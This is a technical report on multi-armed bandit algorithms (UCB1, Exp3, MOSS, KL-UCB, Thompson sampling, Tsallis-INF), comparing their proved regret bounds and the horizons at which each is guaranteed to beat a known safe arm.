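For a uniformly good algorithm, N/T tends to zero, and M is eventually smaller than T^a for every positive a. So ln(T/M) exceeds (1 − a) · ln T, and dividing by ln T gives N/ln T ≥ (1 − a)/KL in the limit. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the limit is at least 1/KL. The changed arm need only be slightly better than the old best arm, which brings KL down to the divergence in the theorem.

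Lai and Robbins assumed that the distributions belong to a known family with one unknown parameter, but Garivier and colleagues' argument works for any collection of possible distributions. KL_i is then the smallest divergence (strictly, the infimum) from arm i to any permitted distribution with a mean above μ_best.

### A safe arm makes the problem lopsided

When the only risky arm is worse than the safe arm, knowing the safe arm's mean, μ0, does not reduce the leading term, because the proof changes only the risky arm. For success/failure arms with a safe mean of 0.5 and a risky mean of 0.4, the formula gives 49.7 · ln T plays of the risky arm, or about 457 in 10,000 rounds and 686 in a million. Each play loses 0.1 on average, so the player falls about 46 and 69 units behind the safe arm, respectively. A uniformly good player never stops playing the worse arm occasionally, although the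 average loss per round tends to zero.

If the risky arm is better, the safe arm is the inferior one, and the proof would need a second problem in which the safe arm's mean is higher than the risky arm's. No such problem exists, because the player knows that the safe arm's mean is μ0. Lai and Robbins excluded this case by assuming that every possible mean has another possible mean just above it, which is false for a safe arm because it has only one possible mean. In the version of Garivier and colleagues, the smallest divergence over an empty collection counts as infinite, so the required number of plays of the safe arm is 1/∞ times ln T, which is zero.

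An empty lower bound does not prove that low regret is possible, but a small change to the stopping rule from the previous section does. In round t, let the player choose the risky arm if

(average of the risky arm) + √(ln t/s) > μ0,

where s is the number of its plays so far, and otherwise choose the safe arm. The player tries the risky arm in the first round. Because ln t keeps rising, they can return to it after leaving. If the risky arm is better by Δ, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of choosing the safe arm in round t to the sum of exp(−2sΔ² − 2 ln t) over all possible s, which is less than 1/(2Δ²t²). These probabilities have a finite sum over all rounds. The total regret never exceeds 0.33/Δ, even over an endless game.

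When the safe arm has mean 0.5 and the risky arm 0.6, the player therefore loses at most about 3.2 units to mistaken returns to the safe arm, however long the game lasts. If the risky arm has mean 0.4 instead, regret keeps growing, from about 92 units after 10,000 rounds, the same as under the original stopping rule, to 138 after a million. The player can learn about the risky arm only by playing it, which on average earns more than the safe arm in the first case and less in the second.

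With several risky arms, regret usually grows logarithmically even if one of them beats the safe arm. In the five-arm example, with rewards of 1 or 0, each of the three bad arms might still have a mean above 0.6, so the player must keep testing them. Together they contribute 7.4 · ln T to the lower bound. The safe arm would add another 4.9 · ln T if the player did not know its mean. At 10,000 rounds, knowing the safe arm's mean reduces the formula's value from about 113 to 68.

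### An advertising decision with a known baseline

*Bounded Regret for Finite-Armed Structured Bandits* (Lattimore and Munos, 2014) studies problems in which one unknown quantity θ determines the means of all arms. In its main example, a company decides every week whether to buy a new form of advertising. The company knows its results without advertising, which the paper sets to zero, and θ is the unknown average gain from advertising. This is a bandit problem with one safe and one risky arm.

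Their algorithm, UCB-S, keeps a list of all values of θ that agree with the observed averages within a margin of error, and chooses the arm with the highest mean under any of those values. Regret stays below a fixed ceiling if a close enough estimate of the best arm's mean is sufficient to show that the arm is the best. The advertising example meets this condition when θ is positive, because an estimate of the advertising arm's mean within θ of the truth is still above zero. It fails the condition when θ is negative, because the best arm is then the baseline, whose mean is zero whether or not advertising works. The resulting regret bounds are of order ln(1/θ)/θ for small positive θ and (ln T)/|θ| for negative θ.

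The ceiling can be high. For rewards between 0 and 1 and an advantage of 0.1, their formula gives about 772 units, compared with 3.2 for the simple rule above, which is designed for this one problem. In simulations with normal rewards, UCB-S had much lower regret than ordinary UCB when advertising was worthwhile. UCB-S had slightly higher regret when advertising was not worthwhile, because it could not exploit the known baseline and its margins of error were wider.

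Lattimore and Munos also prove that no algorithm can escape this trade-off, and their result applies at a finite horizon. Rewards are normal with variance 1, and the safe arm is the same in two problems. Let R_worse be the regret if the risky arm is worse by Δ, and R_better the regret if it is better by Δ. Then

R_worse ≥ (1 + ln(2TΔ²))/(8Δ) − R_better/2,

R_better ≥ (TΔ/2) · exp(−4Δ · R_worse) − R_worse.

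The first inequality implies that a player whose regret is bounded when the arm is better must accept logarithmic regret when it is worse. The second implies that if regret is bounded when the arm is worse, it is linear when the arm is better. For example, with Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, a player who accepts a loss of 10 units on a bad arm can play it 100 times. The same player must then lose at least 906 units when the arm is good, out of a possible gain of 100,000.

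Lattimore and Munos state the theorem for differences of at least Δ, but their proof sets the divergence per play at 4Δ², which is too low if the differences are much larger than Δ. When both differences equal Δ, the two versions of the risky arm have means 2Δ apart and the actual divergence is 2Δ², so the inequalities are valid but weaker than necessary. Using the exact divergence raises the minimum loss in the example from 906 to 6,757 units.

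### A limit without a date

The Lai–Robbins theorem describes regret as T tends to infinity and gives no bound for any particular horizon. An algorithm could play arm 1 for the first billion rounds, then switch to an excellent learning rule, and still be uniformly good. If arm 1 is best, that algorithm has zero regret over those billion rounds, which the theorem allows.

The regret of sensible algorithms can also stay below the formula for a long time. Garivier and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling on six success/failure arms with means from 0.005 to 0.05. Its regret remained far below the lower bound, which they describe as out of reach unless T is extremely large. In *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, Balsubramani (2026) examined algorithms that attain the Lai–Robbins limit as T grows and found that their regret was below it at every horizon tested.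 Balsubramani concludes that the asymptotic formula overstates the regret that must be incurred at practical horizons.

Garivier and colleagues prove a version of the bound for finite T, for algorithms that never play an inferior arm more than C · (ln T)/Δ² times on average. It subtracts a correction of order ln(ln T) from the leading term, and that correction includes nine times ln(ln T). With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and C = 1, the bound becomes positive only at around 10^14 rounds. Garivier and colleagues were looking for the correct order of the correction rather than a small constant, so other choices in the proof would change that number.

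The information inequality holds at every horizon, but it gives smaller figures than the asymptotic formula. Under the simple rule with a safe arm of 0.5, the player chooses the safe arm at most 32 times on average if the risky arm has mean 0.6. Putting M = 32 and T = 10,000 into the inequality shows that any player with this property must try the risky arm at least 61 times if its mean is 0.4 instead. The asymptotic formula gives 457 plays, and the rule makes about 920.

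The formula therefore does not give a lower limit on the break-even horizon. For unit-variance Gaussian rewards and an advantage of 0.1 over a single inferior arm, 2(ln T)/Δ falls below T · g at about 1,460 rounds. At that point an algorithm may have much less regret than the formula gives, so it may already be ahead of the known arm.

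## 1995 to 2002: guarantees at every horizon, and the number of rounds they imply

Two papers from 2002 gave regret bounds with explicit constants that hold at every horizon, which the Lai–Robbins theorem does not. Each bound therefore implies a break-even horizon. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proved a logarithmic bound for UCB1 in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) proved a √T bound for Exp3 in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, having introduced the algorithm in 1995 with a weaker guarantee.

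### UCB1

UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". The player begins by playing every arm once. In each later round, the player calculates an index for every arm i,

(average reward of arm i) + √(2 ln t/n_i),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n_i is the number of times the player has chosen arm i. The player then chooses the arm with the highest index. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. After 1,000 rounds it is 0.37 for an arm with 100 plays and 0.19 for an arm with 400.

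Without the bonus, the player would be greedy and, as Belmega and colleagues point out, could drop the best arm for good after a few poor results. The bonus slowly raises the index of a neglected arm until the player tries it again. If the player is too optimistic about a bad arm, further plays correct the mistake by shrinking the bonus and bringing the average closer to the true mean.

Lai and Robbins used optimistic estimates in 1985, but these were hard to compute and depended on the whole sequence of rewards from an arm. In 1995, Rajeev Agrawal proposed indices that depend only on the arm's total reward, and UCB1 is a simple variant of one of them.

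### Why UCB1 soon neglects an inferior arm

The proof counts the plays of one inferior arm i with gap Δ_i. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of s rewards between 0 and 1 exceeds its mean by c or more with probability at most exp(−2sc²), and the same bound applies to falling short of the mean by c or more. If c is the bonus √(2 ln t/s), this bound is exp(−4 ln t), or 1/t⁴.

Suppose the player chooses arm i in round t although another arm is better. The index of arm i must then be at least as high as the index of the best arm, which requires at least one of the following:

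- the best arm's average is below its mean by at least its bonus;
- arm i's average is above its mean by at least its bonus;
- the gap Δ_i is smaller than twice arm i's bonus.

If none of these held, the best arm's index would be above μ_best, and arm i's index would be below μ_i plus twice its bonus, which is at most μ_best. The player would then have chosen the best arm.

Twice the bonus is no larger than the gap once arm i has had 8(ln T)/Δ_i² plays. After that, the player can choose arm i only in a round where one of the two averages is unusually far from its mean. The proof does not know how often the player has chosen each arm by round t, so it adds up the probabilities for all possible pairs of play counts. There are at most t² such pairs, each contributing at most 2/t⁴, so the total for round t is at most 2/t². Summed over all rounds, this is π²/3, or about 3.3 plays. Allowing one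 more play for rounding gives

E[N_i] ≤ 8(ln T)/Δ_i² + 1 + π²/3.

Multiplying by the gap and adding up the inferior arms gives the full bound,

R_T ≤ 8 · Σ (ln T)/Δ_i + (1 + π²/3) · Σ Δ_i.

The first term dominates unless T is very small. The bound holds for any reward distributions between 0 and 1, and the player doesn't need to know the gaps or the horizon. Auer and colleagues add that the arms' rewards may depend on one another. A single arm's rewards need not be identically distributed either, as long as the expected reward given the arm's earlier rewards is μ_i in every round.

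The constant 8 comes partly from counting the arms' unusual averages in pairs. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) counts them separately for each arm. Each arm has at most t possible play counts, so a failure probability of 1/t³ is small enough, and the bonus can shrink to √(1.5 (ln t)/n_i). The leading term in the number of plays then falls from 8(ln T)/Δ_i² to 6(ln T)/Δ_i², and the extra 1 + π²/3 stays the same.

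### Exp3

UCB1's guarantee requires each arm to have a fixed mean. Auer and his co-authors gave the example of routing data packets through a network, where each route's performance changes with the traffic and no simple statistical model may fit. *Gambling in a rigged casino* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1995) assumes only that rewards lie in a known range. An opponent who knows the player's algorithm may even choose the rewards. Exp3 chooses at random because, if it always made the same choice after the same history, the opponent could give a reward of 0 to the arm about to be played and 1 to all the others.

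Each arm has a weight w_i, which starts at 1. The player picks a number γ between 0 and 1, and in every round plays arm i with probability

p_i = (1 − γ) · w_i/(sum of all weights) + γ/K.

The player picks an arm uniformly at random in a share γ of the rounds and favours arms with large weights in the rest. After receiving a reward x from the chosen arm, the player estimates that arm's reward as x divided by the probability of having chosen it, and every other arm's reward as 0. The player then multiplies each arm's weight by exp(γ/K · estimate), so the weight grows exponentially with the arm's estimated total reward.

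Dividing by the probability corrects for the rewards the player does not see. If an arm is chosen with probability 0.05 and its reward would be 1, its estimate is 20 in about one round out of twenty and 0 in the others, which averages 1. In general, the average estimate for an arm with reward x is p_i · (x/p_i) = x. These importance-weighted estimates are right on average but vary widely. The uniform share γ keeps every p_i at or above γ/K, so no estimate can exceed K/γ.

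The proof follows the sum of the weights. This sum can grow quickly only if the player earns a lot, because each round's growth is tied to the reward received, apart from a small correction for the size of the estimates. But the sum is also at least as large as the weight of any single arm, which reflects that arm's estimated total. Comparing the two shows that the player cannot fall far behind any arm. After averaging over the random choices, the expected shortfall against the best arm is at most

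(e − 1) · γ · T + (K ln K)/γ,

where e is about 2.718. The first term covers the random trials and the variability of the estimates, and the second covers the time needed to shift the weights away from an even start. The sum is smallest when γ = √(K ln K/((e − 1)T)). The result is

R_T ≤ 2√(e − 1) · √(TK ln K) ≤ 2.63 · √(TK ln K).

Auer and colleagues measure the shortfall against whichever arm turns out to have the highest total reward. When rewards are random with fixed means, the expected value of that highest total is at least T · μ_best, so the bound also applies to regret as defined here.

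The 1995 paper proved only a bound of about 2.38 · T^(2/3) · (K ln K)^(1/3) for nearly the same algorithm. Its proof used only the fact that the rescaled estimates lie between 0 and 1. The 2002 proof also uses the fact that large estimates are rare. An estimate of x/p_i occurs with probability p_i, so its square averages x²/p_i, which is much less than the square of its largest possible value. With five arms and 10,000 rounds, the new tuning reduces the share of uniformly random trials from 7.4 to 2.2 per cent.

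### A worst-case limit for every algorithm

The same authors proved that the √T in Exp3's bound is unavoidable without further assumptions. For any number of arms K ≥ 2, any horizon T and any algorithm, there is a bandit problem on which the regret is at least

(1/20) · min{√(KT), T}.

The problem uses random rewards and needs no adversary. Every arm gives a reward of 1 or 0. One arm, picked at random, has mean 1/2 + ε, and the rest have mean 1/2. For K arms and T ≥ K rounds, ε is (1/4)√(K/T). With five arms and 10,000 rounds, the good arm's mean is only 0.5056.

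Suppose the player faces K arms that all have mean 1/2, so each arm is played T/K times on average. Now suppose the mean of one arm rises by ε. Each play of that arm provides information of order ε², as measured by the KL divergence, so T/K plays provide information of order ε²T/K. With the chosen ε, this is a small constant, and the player's behaviour can change only a little. The good arm therefore receives at most a share of 1/K + 0.27 of all plays on average, and every other play loses ε. With two arms, the resulting regret is at least 0.058√(KT), and the coefficient is rounded down to 1/20 in the theorem. With five arms, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.13√(KT), or about 30 units in 10,000 rounds, while Exp3's upper bound is 744.

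The upper and lower bounds differ by a constant and a factor of √(ln K), which the MOSS algorithm removed in 2009. Neither bound contradicts UCB1's logarithmic one, because the hardest problem changes with the horizon, as it does in Vogel's result. Besson and Kaufmann (2018) note in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* that the logarithmic bound may be far above √(KT) when the gaps are very small. A guarantee that does not depend on the gaps is then more useful.

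UCB1 also has a worst-case guarantee. Arms with gaps below a threshold δ add at most δT to the regret in total, and each of the other arms adds at most about 8(ln T)/δ. Choosing δ to balance the two terms gives a bound of roughly 5.7√(KT ln T). *Online Learning* (2019) proves a bound of the same order for a wider class of rewards, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the gap-dependent and worst-case bounds for UCB side by side.

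### The break-even horizons

In the five-arm example, the gaps are 0.1 for the safe arm and 0.2 for each of the three bad arms, so the sum of 1/Δ_i is 10 + 15 = 25. UCB1's bound becomes

R_T ≤ 200 · ln T + 3.

This bound is smaller than T · g = 0.1 · T once T exceeds about 19,800 rounds. At T = 19,800, ln T is 9.89, and the bound and 0.1 · T are both about 1,980.

For Exp3, K ln K is 5 × 1.609 = 8.05, and the bound is about 7.44√T. This falls below 0.1T after about 5,530 rounds, when both are about 553.

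In the second version of the example, all gaps are ten times smaller. The table gives the break-even horizons for both versions. The third row assumes that the player uses the known mean μ0 as the safe arm's index in every round, without a bonus. The good arm's index almost never falls below μ0, so the player chooses the safe arm less than once on average, and the safe arm's term in the logarithmic bound disappears.

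| Bound | g = 0.1 | g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1, original | 19,800 | 2.98 million |
| UCB1, smaller bonus | 14,400 | 2.19 million |
| UCB1, safe arm's index fixed at μ0 | 11,200 | 1.72 million |
| Exp3, 1995 bound | 108,600 | 109 million |
| Exp3, 2002 bound | 5,530 | 553,000 |

As with explore-then-commit, dividing the gaps by ten multiplies the horizon by 100 under a √T bound and by 1,000 under a T^(2/3) bound. For UCB1 the factor is about 150, because ln T also rises from 9.9 to 14.9. An online shop with 1,000 visitors a day would reach UCB1's horizon in 20 days with the original gaps and in about eight years with the smaller ones.

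Exp3 has the shorter horizon, even though its bound grows with the square root of T and UCB1's only with the logarithm. In both versions of the example, UCB1's bound requires T to exceed about 20(ln T)/g², and Exp3's requires 55.3/g². UCB1's condition would be easier to meet only if ln T were below 2.8, or T below about 16, but at the break-even horizons ln T is between 9 and 15. With g = 0.1, UCB1's bound falls below Exp3's only after about 95,000 rounds, when the player has long been ahead under either guarantee. After a million rounds, UCB1's bound is 2,766 and Exp3's is 7,437.

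Break-even comes when the horizon T is of order 1/g², where g is the gap between the arms. The gap is then of order 1/√T, which is the worst size for a given horizon. Garivier and colleagues describe the growth of regret as a sequence of phases. At first a player chooses all arms about equally often, and regret grows almost linearly. Then the differences between the arms become visible. Regret grows logarithmically only in the last phase, when the player is just confirming which arm is best. A player usually overtakes the safe arm before that last phase.

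A √T bound does not always give a shorter horizon than a logarithmic one. UCB1's worst-case bound, with a constant of 5.7 and an extra logarithm, guarantees a gain in the first version only after about 195,000 rounds. A logarithmic bound with a small enough constant would also guarantee a gain sooner than Exp3's bound. Auer and colleagues' paper on UCB1 also gives a more complicated algorithm, UCB2, which plays the chosen arm in blocks of increasing length. The leading constant in its bound can be arbitrarily close to 1/2, compared with 8 for UCB1. But the bound also contains a term that does not depend on T and grows without limit as the leading constant approaches 1/2, so the horizon does not shrink sixteenfold.

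### Counting the plays UCB1 actually makes

Counting plays is the easiest way to see why 19,800 rounds is an overstatement. In the five-arm example, the player is ahead once the good arm has more expected plays than the three bad arms combined. At 19,800 rounds, the proof allows up to 7,919 expected plays of the safe arm and 1,983 of each bad arm. That leaves at least 5,932 for the good arm, against at most 5,949 for the bad arms, which is about break-even again. Counting plays does not lower the figure as long as we assume that every inferior arm is played as often as the proof allows.

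Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, found a formula for the number of plays each arm really gets. The player always chooses the arm with the highest index, and playing an arm lowers its bonus, so the indices of all arms stay close together. Ignoring the randomness in the averages, one can treat them as equal. Let n be the number of plays of the best arm. Setting μ_i + √(2(ln T)/N_i) equal to μ_best + √(2(ln T)/n) gives

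N_i = n/(1 + Δ_i · √(n/(2 ln T)))².

The plays must add up to T, which determines n. Han and colleagues prove, for normally distributed rewards and a range of bonus sizes, that the ratio of actual to calculated numbers of plays is close to 1, and they give explicit limits on the error. This report uses the formula as an approximation for rewards of 0 or 1.

In 408 rounds, UCB1 plays the good arm about 161 times, the safe arm 86 times and each bad arm 54 times. The three bad arms together also get about 161 plays, so the expected surplus over the safe arm is back at zero. UCB1 overtakes the safe arm at around 400 rounds, nearly fifty times sooner than its bound guarantees. Its expected deficit before then is small, at about 2 units. For an advantage of 0.01, UCB1 overtakes the safe arm at around 76,000 rounds, compared with the 2.98 million given by the bound.

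The bound first guarantees a gain at round 19,800. At that round, the formula gives a regret of about 330, compared with the bound's 1,980, so the player already has more than four fifths of the possible gain.

Much of the difference arises because the proof allows for an inferior arm's average being a full bonus too high, so it assumes the arm may be played until twice its bonus is smaller than the gap. In a typical run the average is close to the mean, and the player largely stops choosing the arm once the bonus has shrunk to about the size of the gap. That takes 2(ln T)/Δ_i² plays, a quarter of the number the proof allows. Even that figure is too high at moderate horizons, because the best arm's index is still well above its mean. Han and colleagues show that the logarithmic formula is accurate only when the gaps are much larger than √(K(ln T)/T) times the standard deviation of the rewards.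 For five arms with rewards of 1 or 0, this threshold is about 0.14 at 400 rounds, above the smallest gap of 0.1.

The formula also changes the comparison between the two algorithms. At 5,530 rounds, the regret bound is 553 for Exp3 and about 1,730 for UCB1, but UCB1's regret by the formula is only about 210. Exp3's shorter break-even horizon comes from comparing proven bounds rather than actual regret, so UCB1 may well be the better choice on arms with fixed means.

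Auer and colleagues also tested UCB1-Tuned, a variant that replaces UCB1's bonus with a tighter one based on each arm's observed variance. It did substantially better than UCB1 in essentially all of their experiments, which ran for 100,000 plays on seven sets of success/failure arms, but they could not prove a regret bound for it. A player using it could reasonably expect to gain sooner, but had no guarantee of when. They also tested a rule that plays a random arm with a probability proportional to 1/t and otherwise plays the arm with the best average. This rule was almost always the best when its parameters were tuned to the problem, but its performance dropped quickly when they were poorly tuned. Its guarantee also requires the player to know a lower limit on the gaps.

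### When the player does not know the horizon

UCB1 is an anytime algorithm, meaning the player does not need to know T and the bound holds after every round of the same run. Basic Exp3 is a fixed-horizon algorithm because the best value of γ depends on T. A clinical trial may have a fixed number of patients, but a website owner seldom knows how many visitors are still to come.

Tuning Exp3 for too short or too long a horizon can weaken its guarantee. In the five-arm example, the bound breaks even at 5,530 rounds only if the player tunes for that horizon, which makes γ about 0.029. If the player then continues past 5,530 rounds, the term (e − 1) · γ · T keeps growing by 0.05 per round, so the bound never guarantees more than half of the possible gain of 0.1 per round. Tuning for a million rounds instead makes γ about 0.002 and gives a much lower guaranteed regret over the whole game, but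 the weights then change so slowly that the bound guarantees a gain only after about 38,600 rounds.

The usual remedy is the doubling trick, which Besson and Kaufmann trace to the 1995 paper on Exp3. The player tunes the algorithm for a short guessed horizon. If the game outlasts that horizon, the player discards everything learned, doubles the guess and starts again. With a regret bound of C√T, the successive runs contribute at most C√1, C√2, C√4 and so on. Each term is √2 times the one before, so the sum is at most √2/(√2 − 1), or about 3.41, times C√T. Besson and Kaufmann calculate that multiplying the guess by about 2.62 each time, instead of 2, reduces the factor to 3.33.

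A factor of 3.41 in regret becomes a factor of 11.7 in the break-even horizon, because the horizon depends on the square of the constant. For Exp3 in the five-arm example, 5,530 rounds become about 64,500. Auer and colleagues also describe an anytime version, Exp3.1, which quadruples a limit and restarts each time the best arm's estimated total reward passes it. Its constant is 10.5 instead of 2.63, and its bound has additional terms that do not depend on T. If nothing is known about the best arm's total reward except that it cannot exceed T, the guaranteed gain begins at about 90,000 rounds. The bound is tighter when that total is small, because it depends on the total rather than on the number of rounds.

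Doubling the horizon is a poor choice for an algorithm with logarithmic regret. There are about log₂ T blocks, and even the middle ones add about half as much regret as the last, so the total is of order (ln T)². At a million rounds this is roughly ten times the regret of a single run with the right horizon. Besson and Kaufmann prove that the problem remains for any constant growth factor. Much faster growth avoids it. If each new horizon is the square of the last, for example, its logarithm doubles each time, and the total regret is at most about four times the logarithmic bound. However, these faster sequences do not quite preserve a √T bound, because a game may end soon after the player has tuned the algorithm for a far longer one.

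The doubling trick is still used for harder versions of the problem. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) applies it to arms whose rewards rise with use. The first guess at the horizon is four rounds per arm. The player spends half of each block estimating how good the best arm can become within that time and the other half using the estimate, then doubles the guess.

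## 2009 to 2026: algorithms with smaller regret constants

The break-even horizon guaranteed by a √T bound is proportional to the square of the bound's constant, so halving the constant cuts the horizon to a quarter. In the five-arm example, a bound of C√(KT) gives a horizon of 500 · C² rounds for an advantage of 0.1 and 50,000 · C² rounds for an advantage of 0.01. Since 2009, researchers have found algorithms whose worst-case bounds grow more slowly than those of UCB1 and Exp3. However, several of these bounds were proved with constants so large that Exp3's older bound still gives a shorter break-even horizon.

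### MOSS

UCB1's worst-case bound contains a factor √(ln T) that is missing from the lower bound of order √(KT). Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck removed this factor in 2009 with MOSS, short for "minimax optimal strategy in the stochastic case". The idea goes back to a 1987 paper by Lai, according to *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025). The player chooses the arm with the highest index

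(average reward of arm i) + √(max{ln(T/(K · n_i)), 0}/n_i).

T/K is each arm's share of the rounds if they are divided equally. The MOSS bonus shrinks to zero as an arm's number of plays approaches T/K, and it stays at zero after that. With five arms and 10,000 rounds, T/K is 2,000. At the end, UCB1 adds 0.43 to the average of an arm with 100 plays and 0.10 to the average of an arm with 2,000. MOSS adds 0.17 to the first and nothing to the second.

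UCB1's bonus keeps the probability of underestimating an arm equally small however often the player has tried it. The player needs less caution with a well-tested arm, because its observed average is close to its mean and an error about it adds little regret per round. Garivier, Hadiji and colleagues (2018) analyse MOSS with a bonus smaller by a factor of √2 in *KL-UCB-switch*. After n plays, the best arm's index is then below its mean with probability at most Kn/T, and the shortfall is typically of order 1/√n. Over T rounds, the expected loss is of order T · (Kn/T) · (1/√n) = K√n. This is largest when the arm reaches its equal share of the rounds, n = T/K, where it equals √(KT).

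Audibert and Bubeck's original regret bound for MOSS was 49√(KT), as quoted in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021). This bound grows more slowly than those of Exp3 and UCB1, but its large constant made it a weaker guarantee for any practical number of arms and rounds. In the five-arm example, it guarantees a gain only after 1.2 million rounds, compared with 5,530 for Exp3. Exp3's bound has an extra factor of √(ln K) but stays below MOSS's for any K up to about 10^150. UCB1's worst-case bound of roughly 5.7√(KT ln T) stays below MOSS's until about 10^32 rounds.

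Later proofs reduced the constant. *Selective Reviews of Bandit Problems in AI via a Statistical View* (2024) gives a bound of 39√(KT) plus the sum of the gaps, for rewards that vary no more than a normal distribution with variance 1. Rewards between 0 and 1 meet this condition even when doubled, which halves the constant to 19.5 and puts the break-even horizon at about 190,000 rounds. Garivier, Hadiji and their co-authors obtain 17√(KT) + K − 1. The K − 1 covers the opening plays, 13√(KT) the rounds in which the best arm's index is too low, and 4√(KT) the rounds in which the chosen arm's index is too high. This bound lowers the break-even horizon to 144,600 rounds. If the player does not know T and uses the current round t instead, the constant rises to 30.

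MOSS also has a logarithmic bound, which *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives as (K/Δ) · ln(TΔ²/K), up to a constant, where Δ is the smallest gap. A single arm close to the best therefore raises every arm's contribution to the bound. In the five-arm example, K/Δ is 50, whereas the corresponding sum of 1/Δ_i in UCB1's bound is 25.

### KL-UCB and Thompson sampling

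UCB1 and MOSS give the same bonus to an arm that succeeds half the time and to one that almost never succeeds, although the second arm's average is much more stable. KL-UCB adapts the bonus to the observed average. For rewards of 1 or 0, the index of an arm is the highest success rate q for which

n_i · kl(average, q) ≤ ln t.

After 1,000 rounds, an arm with 100 plays and an average reward of 0.4 has a KL-UCB index of 0.585, compared with 0.77 under UCB1. If the average is 0.05, the indices are 0.172 and 0.42.

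In 2011, two groups proved that algorithms of this kind reach the Lai–Robbins limit for binary rewards, including the constant. Korda and colleagues published a proof for Thompson sampling in 2013. In Thompson sampling, which works with any number of arms, the player draws a random mean from each arm's posterior distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw.

For the five-arm example with binary rewards, the limit is 12.3 · ln T if the player treats the safe arm as unknown, compared with 200 · ln T in UCB1's bound. Taken alone, 12.3 · ln T falls below 0.1 · T at 826 rounds. Breaking even by then is not guaranteed, because bounds proved for finite T include extra terms that become negligible only much later.

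Worst-case bounds for Thompson sampling took longer. In 2013, Bubeck and Che-Yu Liu proved a regret bound of order √(KT) on average over the prior, which does not guarantee the same order for every fixed set of means. *MOTS* (2020) modifies Thompson sampling to achieve regret of order √(KT) whatever the means are.

### One algorithm with both guarantees

KL-UCB-switch uses a KL index for an arm until that arm has been played (T/K)^(1/5) times, then changes to the MOSS index. Its regret is at most 23√(KT) + K − 1 for any rewards between 0 and 1, and it also reaches the Lai–Robbins limit. A sharper version of the proof replaces ln T with ln T − ln(ln T) in the bound on the number of plays of an inferior arm, and adds a constant. At 10,000 rounds this reduces the leading term by 24 per cent, which helps to explain why good algorithms often have less regret than the Lai–Robbins formula gives.

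Garivier and colleagues simulated a different version of the algorithm from the one they analysed. In the proof, the exponent that sets the switching point is 1/5, so with five arms and 10,000 rounds the player changes to MOSS after only four plays of an arm. The simulations used 8/9, which delays the change to about 860 plays, and left out extra exploration that the anytime proof requires. On two arms with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the simulated version's average regret over 10,000 runs lay between that of MOSS and that of KL-UCB.

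### Tsallis-INF

Unlike these algorithms, Tsallis-INF also has a guarantee when an opponent chooses the rewards. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, count losses instead of rewards, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. As in Exp3, the player divides each observed loss by the probability of having chosen that arm and adds up the results, giving an estimated total loss L_i. In round t the player then chooses arm i with probability

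w_i = t/(L_i − x)²,

where x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This inverse-square rule is the main difference from Exp3, whose probabilities fall exponentially with the estimated loss. If the arms have fixed means, then after t rounds the estimated loss of an inferior arm exceeds that of the best arm by about Δ_i · t. The probability of choosing the inferior arm is therefore about t/(Δ_i · t)², or 1/(Δ_i² · t), which adds up to about (ln T)/Δ_i² plays over T rounds. The player reaches this logarithmic rate without estimating any gap or reserving rounds for random trials.

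The regret never exceeds 4√(KT) + 1, even against an opponent, and the player need not know T. A correction to the loss estimates halves the leading constant, giving a bound of 2√(KT) + 10K · ln T + 16. The player subtracts 1/2 from the observed loss, divides by the probability of choosing that arm, then adds 1/2 back. The estimate is still right on average but varies less. The player skips the correction for arms with very small probabilities. *Connections Between Mirror Descent, Thompson Sampling and the Information Ratio* (Zimmert and Lattimore, 2019) introduced the correction and also gives a bound with leading constant √2 for a known horizon. The leading term of that bound would break even at 1,000 rounds in the five-arm example.

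The other terms in a bound can be larger than the leading one. With the correction, 2√(KT) alone would break even at 2,000 rounds, but the full bound breaks even at 8,940, where its logarithmic term is larger than its √T term. In the gap-dependent bound, the leading term is within a factor of two of the Lai–Robbins limit for means near 1/2. It comes to 25 · ln T in the example, but the bound also contains 28K · ln T, or 140 · ln T. Zimmert and Seldin had to assume a single best arm for this bound, although their simulations suggest that the assumption is unnecessary.

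### The constants and the horizons they give

The table lists the worst-case bounds and their break-even horizons in both versions of the five-arm example. Its second row comes from a general theorem by Zimmert and Seldin that also covers exponential weights, the basis of Exp3.

| Algorithm | Proved bound on regret | Must know T | g = 0.1 | g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3, 2002 | 2.63√(KT ln K) | yes | 5,530 | 553,000 |
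| Exp3 with losses | 2√(KT ln K) + 1 | no | 3,240 | 322,000 |
| MOSS, original proof | 49√(KT) | yes | 1.2 million | 120 million |
| MOSS, shorter proof | 17√(KT) + K − 1 | yes | 144,600 | 14.5 million |
| MOSS, anytime | 30√(KT) + K − 1 | no | 450,000 | 45 million |
| KL-UCB-switch | 23√(KT) + K − 1 | yes | 264,600 | 26.5 million |
| KL-UCB-switch, anytime | 44√(KT) + K − 1 | no | 968,000 | 96.8 million |
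| Tsallis-INF | 4√(KT) + 1 | no | 8,020 | 800,000 |
| Tsallis-INF, corrected estimates | 2√(KT) + 10K ln T + 16 | no | 8,940 | 317,000 |

For an advantage of 0.1, the loss-based version of Exp3 has the shortest horizon, although its growth rate is worse than that of MOSS or Tsallis-INF. The bound 4√(KT) is smaller than 2√(KT ln K) only when ln K > 4, which requires at least 55 arms. For an advantage of 0.01, the corrected Tsallis-INF has a slightly shorter horizon, because its logarithmic term matters less over a longer game.

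A different proof can change these figures more than a different algorithm does. The textbook *Online Learning* proves a bound of 32√((K − 1)T) for Tsallis-INF with half the learning rate. That bound gives a horizon of 409,600 rounds instead of 8,020. The lower learning rate makes the player react more slowly to losses, but this explains little of the 51-fold increase.

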